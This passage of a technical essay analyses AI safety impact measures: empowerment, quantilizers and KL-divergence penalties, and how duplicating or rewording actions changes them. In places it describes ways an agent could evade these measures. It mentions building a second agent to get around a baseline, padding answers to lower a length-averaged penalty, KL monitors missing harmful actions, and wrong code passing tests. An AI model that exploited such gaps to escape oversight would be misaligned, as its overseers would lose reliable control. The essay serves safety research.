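1. Take any distribution over the new names, and add up the probabilities of all the names for each action. This gives a distribution over the old actions.
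2. Both distributions lead to the same observations with the same probabilities, so H(S) is the same.
3. Every copy of an action leaves the same uncertainty about the result, so H(S | A) is also the same. The mutual information is therefore equal.
4. Any distribution over the old actions can arise in this way, for instance by giving an action's whole probability to one of its names. The two lists therefore allow exactly the same values of mutual information, and the largest value is the same.

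Now suppose there are only two results, such as a lamp being on or off, and every action leads to one of them for certain. H(S | A) is then 0, so I(A; S) equals H(S). The entropy of two results is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when both are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by dividing half the probability among the names for "on" and half among the names for "off". The capacity is therefore 1 bit, however many names there are.

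An even choice over names behaves differently. With two names for "on" and one for "off", the lamp goes on with probability 2/3, and the information is

−(2/3) log₂ (2/3) − (1/3) log₂ (1/3) = 0.918 bits

| Names for "on" (with one for "off") | Information with an even choice over names | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.918 bits | 1 bit |
| 9 | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| 99 | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |

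*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) treats a sequence of n actions as one longer action, so the proof also covers sequences that differ only in which copies they use.

Klyubin and colleagues had already answered Turner's 2019 charge, as it applies to duplicate actions, in the 2005 paper that defined empowerment. They wrote that if all the agent's action sequences lead to only two different distributions over observations, the agent can regard them as two "meta-actions".

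Capacity also treats nearly identical actions as only slightly distinct. In the earlier example, where the two hands scare off the fly 50% and 30% of the time, a sensor that registers the fly raises empowerment only from 1.585 to about 1.595 bits. The uniformly random policy doesn't allow for partial distinctions, because the designer must either merge the two knocks or count them separately.

Baram and colleagues arrived at a closely related measure by correcting an exploration bonus for redundant actions. In random environments, this correction is, on average, the mutual information between the action and the next state. An agent that maximizes it for a single step therefore achieves exactly the one-step empowerment.

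The convention for handling useless actions also makes little difference. According to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), researchers usually give an agent the same number of actions in every state, and an action such as walking into a wall leaves it where it was. The paper instead lets the number of actions vary by state, but says the predictions should be similar. If the agent can already stay put, walking into a wall has the same result.

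### Where the description does matter

The proof needs the maximum over action distributions, so any estimate that fixes the distribution can vary with the list of actions, as the table shows. An estimate made by counting the different results of a random sample of actions can also vary with the list. With 99 names for "on" and one for "off", ten random draws miss "off" about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 bits instead of 1.

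Counting the horizon in steps causes a separate problem, even when the maximum is computed exactly. In the nested menu, the robot first chooses between "leave" and "touch", so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, compared with 1.585 bits for the flat menu. After two steps it can be in any of four states, including the one where it has only chosen "touch", so its empowerment is 2 bits. The flat menu still gives 1.585. Measuring after one complete pass through the menu gives 1.585 bits for both.

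Dividing time into shorter steps has a similar effect. An agent on the endless grid can reach 41 cells in four steps, so its empowerment is 5.36 bits. If each step is half as long, so that every move takes two steps, and the horizon stays at four steps, the agent can reach only 13 cells and its empowerment falls to 3.70 bits. Setting the horizon in seconds avoids this.

The proof also fails if the observation contains the name of the action. If the agent observes a log of its actions, two copies of "switch on" lead to different observations because the log records which one it used. This often happens with language-model agents, since their output becomes part of the transcript they see next. An agent that can write any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has at least 312 bits of empowerment over the transcript, whether the text deletes a database or has no effect outside the transcript.

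What the sensor registers matters even without a log. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid that the agent could push. When the sensor registered the box's position, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. When it registered only the agent's own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. Registering details the agent can't influence, such as a fly that comes and goes, does not increase empowerment.

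In continuous environments without noise, even slightly different pushes usually lead to different states. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment is then always at its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions. It is 3.3 bits with ten levels of force and 6.6 bits with a hundred, although the extra levels are barely distinguishable. Jung and colleagues add a small amount of random noise, which they interpret as the limited precision of the robot's actions or sensors. Nearly identical pushes then add little to empowerment, but someone has to decide how much noise to add.

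### Equal empowerment with different states within reach

Krakovna and colleagues object to empowerment for a reason unrelated to encodings. They consider penalizing a loss of empowerment compared with a baseline state. This would remove the incentive to smash the vase, because knocking it over now carries a penalty of 1.585 bits and lifting it carries none. But the penalty does not account for which states the agent can reach. If the agent destroys the sushi on the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, it may have as many options as before, so its empowerment may not change and the loss of the sushi goes unpenalized.

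Relative reachability would detect the loss because it compares the reachability of each state separately. Empowerment can't, because relabelling the results leaves mutual information unchanged, just as relabelling the actions does. This seems a more serious problem than the one Turner and colleagues named, because calculating the maximum properly fixes a poor estimate but doesn't stop empowerment from treating sushi and vases as interchangeable.

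### Recent estimates for language models and people

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, a capacity, from effective empowerment, the information a particular policy achieves. It reports that no earlier work maximizes potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments. The large-scale methods maximize effective empowerment instead.

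In their version, the agent draws a "skill", a point in a continuous space, evenly at random and then follows a policy that depends on it. They prove that drawing evenly loses nothing, because the policy can assign skills to behaviours in any proportion. With 99 names for "on" and one for "off", the best policy assigns half the skills to "off", whereas drawing evenly from the action names would choose "off" only 1% of the time.

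Ji and colleagues also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, and the discount factor determines how far ahead it tends to be. This averages over odd and even times, which removes the flipping in the corridor, but the discount still has to be corrected when steps get shorter. They also show that in continuous environments, a state can have unlimited empowerment yet offer almost no help in adapting to a new reward, which supports the objection about precision and impact.

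*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment from records of agents' behaviour and treats it as a measure of capability, not as a penalty. Effective empowerment depends on the agent as well as the environment. In a text-based gridworld, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of 0, because its action carries no information. Penalizing effective empowerment would therefore not discourage a robot from reliably smashing every vase.

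Song and colleagues did test one kind of redescription, which words the same state in different ways. For example, "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but an estimator that counts strings treats them as two states. With varied wording, counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits in the gridworld and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their method, which first converts text into numerical representations of its meaning, had errors of 0.048 and 0.127 bits.

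This protects against different wordings of one state, but not against observations that reflect the agent's own mistakes. In simulated customer service for a shop, smaller models invented varied invalid tool calls and received varied error messages. Their estimated empowerment was higher than that of larger models, even though the calls accomplished nothing. All the models completed only 3–7% of these tasks. In the airline version, where they completed 28–34%, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74.

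The estimates did distinguish one kind of action that a safety monitor would want to notice. In a modified shop-administration site, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects approximation error. The robustness test varied the wording of observations, not the names of actions. An easy addition would be to list the same tool under two names. The capacity wouldn't change, but effective empowerment would if the second name made the agent use the tool more often.

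*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the idea to a person working alongside a robot. It calculates a capacity over the whole path of states, close to the repair Turner and colleagues had suggested, and lets the person react to what happens along the way. The maximum covers every way the person could behave, so exact duplicates still make no difference. The paper also reports bits per time window instead of per step. Splitting each step into ten without giving the person new choices would reduce a per-step figure to a tenth but leave the per-window figure unchanged.

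People's sense of control may depend partly on how many actions they have. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) asked 71 participants to choose between virtual rooms in which they would later collect gold. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how predictable the results were. The researchers' measure of control is based on the highest probability with which any action leads to each state, so duplicating an action can't change it. This measure best explained the choices of 50 participants. A count of the actions, which would rise with every duplicate, explained the choices of 17 others better.

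## Reference policies: quantilizers and divergence penalties

Duplicate actions don't change empowerment because it is a maximum over every way of choosing among the listed actions. Methods that use a reference policy instead fix one probability distribution over actions and limit how far the agent may depart from it. The distribution might describe what a careful person would do, or how a language model behaved before its latest round of training. Duplicates are harmless here too if the copies of an action split its original probability. If the designer instead gives every entry in the new list equal probability, the method has the same problems as the random-action baseline.

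### Sampling from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Its designer chooses a reference policy, which Taylor calls the base distribution, and a fraction q. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top until the actions it has passed have a total base probability of q.
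3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the last action takes the total probability past q, only enough of its probability to reach q counts. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base, and as q approaches 0 it comes to choose the best action that the base ever takes.

Let B(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Step 3 divides the base probabilities by q, so Q(a) is never more than B(a)/q. Now let c(a) be some harm that the utility function leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Then

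Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a)

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the expected harm from the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that this is the best possible guarantee for the amount of utility gained. If a rule takes some action t times as often as the base does, and all the harm comes from that action, the rule causes t times the base's expected harm. An agent that always takes the best action from a continuous range has no guarantee, because the base gives each exact action a probability of zero. According to *When to use quantilization*, an agent that maximizes a mixture of utility and the logarithm of base probability has no guarantee either, since it also tends to settle on one action.

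The limit applies to every kind of unusual plan, including building a second agent to get around AUP's no-op baseline. If the base distribution gives building such an agent a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

### What a uniform base does

Suppose there are 100 actions and the one with the highest expected utility is harmful. The table shows how often a 0.1-quantilizer chooses that action with different base distributions.

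| Base distribution | Base's chance of harm | Quantilizer's chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over the 100 actions | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Uniform, with the harmful action listed ten times | 0.092 | 0.92 |
| Uniform, with the harmful action listed eleven times | 0.1 | 1 |
| Uniform, with each harmless action listed ten times | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Original probabilities, with ten names sharing the harmful action's 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

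In the second row, ten of the 109 entries are harmful. They make up 9.2% of the base distribution and all fall within the best tenth, so the quantilizer picks one of them with a probability of about 92% (0.092/0.1).

Taylor's bound holds in every row. The uniform base became about nine times as dangerous when the engineer added the copies, and the quantilizer multiplied that danger by ten, as before. Nothing changes in the last row because the quantilizer ranks actions by utility and sets the cut-off by total probability. An action and its copies all have the same utility, and their combined probability equals the action's probability before it was copied.

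Nested menus and shorter time steps cause a different problem, because the effect of selection multiplies across stages. An agent that picks from the best tenth at each of two stages can follow a particular path up to 100 times as often as the base would, and with ten stages the factor can reach ten billion. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the overall factor at ten, the agent could apply q = 0.1 once to the whole plan, or use its tenth root at each of ten stages, which means keeping the best 79% each time.

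### Hidden benefits and three small tests

The bound assumes that the part of the outcome missing from the utility function can only be harmful. Suppose one of 100 equally likely base actions has a hidden benefit of 100 and another has a hidden harm of 100. These effects average to zero under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer might keep the harmful action and drop the beneficial one, for an expected loss of 10.

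Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which policies have guarantees in such cases. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

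Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a flawed reward. One task rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and outperformed the ordinary agents on the intended measure in all three tasks. The 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better at hopping than plain imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a car-driving task and in video pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. An "action" in these experiments was a way of playing the whole episode, so the factor of 1/q did not compound from step to step.

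### Relative entropy

Most reference policies in use today come with a penalty instead of a cut-off. The penalty is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the agent's policy π and the reference ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) · log₂(π(a)/ρ(a))

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits.

Suppose the reference chooses between two actions with probabilities (1/2, 1/2) and the agent with (3/4, 1/4). The divergence is 0.75 · log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.5, or 0.19 bits. An engineer then gives the first action two names. If both policies split that action's probability equally between the names, the reference's probabilities become (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and the agent's become (3/8, 3/8, 1/4). The divergence is still 0.19 bits.

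This works for any number of names and any split. If a name gets a share w of its action's probability in both policies, w cancels inside the logarithm, and the name contributes w · π(a) · log₂(π(a)/ρ(a)). The shares add up to 1, so the names together contribute the same amount as the action did before.

But if the engineer resets the reference to 1/3 for each of the three names, the divergence falls to 0.02 bits, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Duplicating an action therefore leaves KL divergence unchanged only if the policy and the reference are redescribed together. Halpern and Koller's inference method has a similar condition, since its starting distributions have to correspond across vocabularies.

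A KL limit is looser than the limit a quantilizer imposes in one respect, because it restricts an average. If the reference takes a disastrous action once in a million choices and the agent takes it once in a hundred, leaving the proportions of the other actions unchanged, the divergence is only 0.12 bits. A 0.1-quantilizer would take the action at most once in 100,000 choices.

A divergence penalty also limits the probability of each action if the agent optimizes the penalized reward exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting policy as the reference tilted towards responses with high reward. This policy is proportional to ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β), where ρ(a) is the action's probability under the reference, r(a) is its reward, and β multiplies the divergence, measured with natural logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than exp(1/β) times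 as likely as under the reference. A β of 0.43 gives a factor of about ten, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

### Entropy bonuses and Jaynes's invariant measure

With n listed actions and a uniform reference, the divergence is log₂ n − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choices. For a single choice from a fixed list, penalizing divergence from uniform is therefore the same as adding an entropy bonus. This is why redundant actions distort the exploration bonuses that Baram and colleagues studied.

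In the vase example, lifting earns 1, leaving and knocking earn 0, and β is 0.5. An agent that maximizes reward plus β times entropy knocks the vase over 11% of the time. If the engineer lists "knock" nine times, this rises to 52%. Listing an action k times has the same effect as raising its reward by β · ln k, which is 1.1 here, more than the reward for lifting. If the agent is instead penalized for diverging from a fixed reference policy that splits its original probability of knocking among the nine names, the figure stays at 11%.

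Nesting the menu can change the divergence penalty, but it doesn't change an entropy penalty computed over complete paths. An even spread over leaving, lifting and knocking has an entropy of log₂ 3 bits whether the menu is flat or nested. However, a reference that is uniform at each stage of the nested menu gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the even spread diverges from it by 0.08 bits.

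Jaynes met the same problem with continuous quantities. Suppose all side lengths up to 1 cm are equally likely for the factory's cubes. The entropy of this distribution, −∫ p log₂ p, is 0 bits if we describe the cubes by side length in centimetres and −1.30 bits if we describe them by volume in cubic centimetres. Jaynes replaced the formula with

H = −∫ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/m(x)) dx

where m is a reference density that he called the invariant measure. When someone switches from side length to volume, p and m both change by the same factor at each point, so their ratio doesn't change. If m is uniform over side length, H is 0 in both descriptions. Resetting m to be uniform over volume gives −1.30 bits, much as resetting the reference to uniform changed the divergence above.

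If we know nothing else, maximizing the entropy H relative to a reference measure m returns m, so we can't use the principle of maximum entropy to choose m. Jaynes proposed choosing it from the problem's symmetries, but in Bertrand's chord problem those symmetries depend on how someone produces the chords.

### From tokens to whole answers

For a language model, the penalty can be calculated for a whole answer or token by token, and both give the same expected total.

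1. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This holds for π and for ρ. The marker that ends the answer counts as a token.
2. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log₂(π(answer)/ρ(answer)) is the sum of the same log ratio for each token.
3. Now average over answers written by π. After any given opening, the average of the next token's log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for that token.
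4. The divergence over whole answers is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each token, with openings weighted by how often π writes them.

The proof also covers the nested menu. Suppose the reference leaves, lifts or knocks with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the agent does so with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. On the flat menu, the divergence is 0.25 bits. On the nested menu, the choice between leaving and touching contributes 0.19 bits. The choice between lifting and knocking has a divergence of 0.08 bits, but the agent reaches it only three-quarters of the time, so it contributes 0.06 bits. The total is again 0.25 bits.

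Tool replies add nothing to the penalty, because once the agent has made a given call, the reply has the same probability under either policy and the log ratio is zero. A designer can therefore sum the penalty by token, tool call or script without changing its expected total. AUP lacked this property when an agent deleted a table and loaded a new one.

The equality holds only when the discount factor is 1, the only value *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses for language models. With a lower discount factor, later departures from the reference policy would count for less than earlier ones.

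It also requires summing the log ratios, but *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for research on catalysts, averages them over the length of the answer. If an answer departs from the reference by 10 bits over 20 tokens, the average is 0.5 bits per token. If a different tokenizer splits the same text into 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.25. Adding 20 tokens of padding on which the two models agree has the same effect, so the agent can reduce its penalty by writing more.

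### Two wordings of the same action

Suppose the agent in the earlier example still brings about the first outcome three-quarters of the time but always uses the first of that outcome's two names. Its probabilities are now (3/4, 0, 1/4), while the reference's are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The divergence rises from 0.19 to 0.94 bits, although the agent's effects on the world are the same.

The extra 0.75 bits come from the wording. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) splits the divergence over outputs into the divergence over actions plus the average divergence over wordings of each action. Three-quarters of the time, the agent takes an action that has two equally likely wordings under the reference policy, and it always uses the same one. That adds 1 bit each time, or 0.75 bits on average.

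Differences in wording can add more to the KL divergence from a reference policy than an action that matters. Suppose an answer contains 20 places where the reference chooses evenly between two synonyms. An agent that always uses the same synonym in each place has a divergence of 20 bits. Deleting a file every time, when the reference would do so once in a thousand runs, adds only about 10 bits. Someone who uses KL divergence to monitor changes in an agent's behaviour may therefore be alerted to a change in style but miss a more important change in what the agent does.

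The problem is smaller for an agent that optimizes perfectly. Mu and colleagues show that if all wordings of an action earn the same reward and have the same consequences, the best policy keeps the reference policy's mix of wordings and so incurs no penalty for style. In real training, however, a reward model that scores one phrasing slightly higher is enough to shift the mix.

Before calculating the divergence, a designer can also merge outputs that execute the same action, as Baram and colleagues did with duplicates. This is practical for tool calls, where a program can recognize that two strings run the same query. Merging is much harder for free text, because someone has to decide which sentences have the same effect.

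*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with a penalty that takes account of meaning. In its example, the input is a small picture of a cat. The reference model favours the word "cat", one trained model favours "kitten" and another favours "table". KL divergence doesn't capture that "kitten" is closer in meaning to "cat" than "table" is.

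The Wasserstein distance can account for two words naming the same action, because it uses a distance between each pair of words. It measures the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance is 0 between two names for one action and 1 between different actions, both agents in the example above get a penalty of 0.25, whether or not the wording changes.

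Na and colleagues use an approximation of this distance and take the distances between tokens from the reference model's numerical representations of them. In tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers above those from ordinary KL training 61% of the time for summaries and 62% for dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so 53% of the time for summaries.

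The method compares tokens one position at a time, so it can still measure a large distance between "I deleted the table" and "the table is gone". Similar meaning also doesn't reliably predict similar effects. "Enable" and "disable" appear in similar sentences and may get similar representations, but replacing "enable" with "disable" in a command can switch off an alarm.

### The penalty in language-model training

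KL penalties are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce answers that score well with a reward model trained on people's preferences. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls such a penalty the most common way to keep a model from exploiting errors in the learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the reward comes at the end of the answer and the KL penalty is spread over its tokens.

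Developers can't add up the divergence over every possible answer, so they estimate it from samples. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* applies the sum rule by comparing the two models' full distributions for each next token, instead of only the probabilities of the token that the model wrote. This estimate has the same average as the single-token one but varies less.

Developers disagree about how much of the penalty to keep. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several papers from 2025 that report better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) agrees that a fixed reference can hold back a model that needs to change a lot, but says removing the penalty is often unwise because unconstrained training often leads to incoherent text. Both arguments are about performance and fluency, and neither considers the penalty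 as a limit on side effects. A team that drops the penalty because scores improve also gives up whatever limit on side effects it provided.

### Where the reference comes from

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reference in language-model training is typically a frozen copy of the model, saved after it was trained on example answers and before reinforcement learning begins. This copy takes the description of the action space as input, and its probabilities may change when the wording changes, so an engineer can't carry them over to a new description as a fixed table.

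Mu and colleagues measured this kind of sensitivity in a small trained model that operates simple web pages. They kept the available actions, their effects and the reference probabilities the same, and changed only how the prompt presented the task. With the original prompt, the model completed 85.0% of its tasks. Reassigning the codes that stand for the actions lowered this to between 57.1% and 68.2%, depending on the new codes. Reversing the order of the fields in the prompt lowered it to 19.2%.

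A frozen reference is also a language model, so it may well be just as sensitive to how actions are described. Mu and colleagues warn that a new encoding can change the reference, and that experimenters who want to hold it fixed have to check that it stays the same. Suppose the reference used "send email" with probability 0.3, and a designer then adds a second name for the tool. Instead of dividing that 0.3 between the two names, the reference might give each of them 0.25. It would then send emails half the time, and the agent could do the same without any penalty. For a short menu of actions, the designer could record the original probabilities and split them by hand, but this isn't feasible for open-ended text.

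Quantilizers need a base distribution too, usually one modelled on human behaviour. A base that imitates people includes their mistakes, and a 0.1-quantilizer can make those mistakes up to ten times as common. A very accurate prediction of one person's next action is also a poor base, because it puts nearly all the probability on a single action and leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. A designer could instead give each action a weight that falls as its AUP penalty rises. But dividing those weights by their total over the list of actions would make the base depend on duplicate actions in the list again, even though AUP itself does not.

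Staying close to a reference limits harm only if the reference is safe. If the reference is a frozen model that deletes the wrong file in 1% of its runs, an agent that behaves identically has a divergence of zero. AUP would penalize each deletion because it compares actions with a no-op.

The penalty also treats good and bad answers alike if they earn the same reward. Suppose a program checks a model's code with a few tests. Under the reference, 5% of answers are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. With a reward of 1 for passing and β of about 0.43, about 26% of the best policy's answers are wrong but pass, and this share rises towards 50% as β approaches 0. At every β, half of the passing answers are wrong, as under the reference.

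In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove more generally that no adjustment based only on the training record, including a penalty for departing from a reference, can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also losing correct ones. The same record is compatible with either kind of answer being correct, so an adjustment that helps in one case does harm in the other. Moya and colleagues instead check some accepted answers independently and use the results to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced the number of wrongly accepted answers and increased the number of correct ones.
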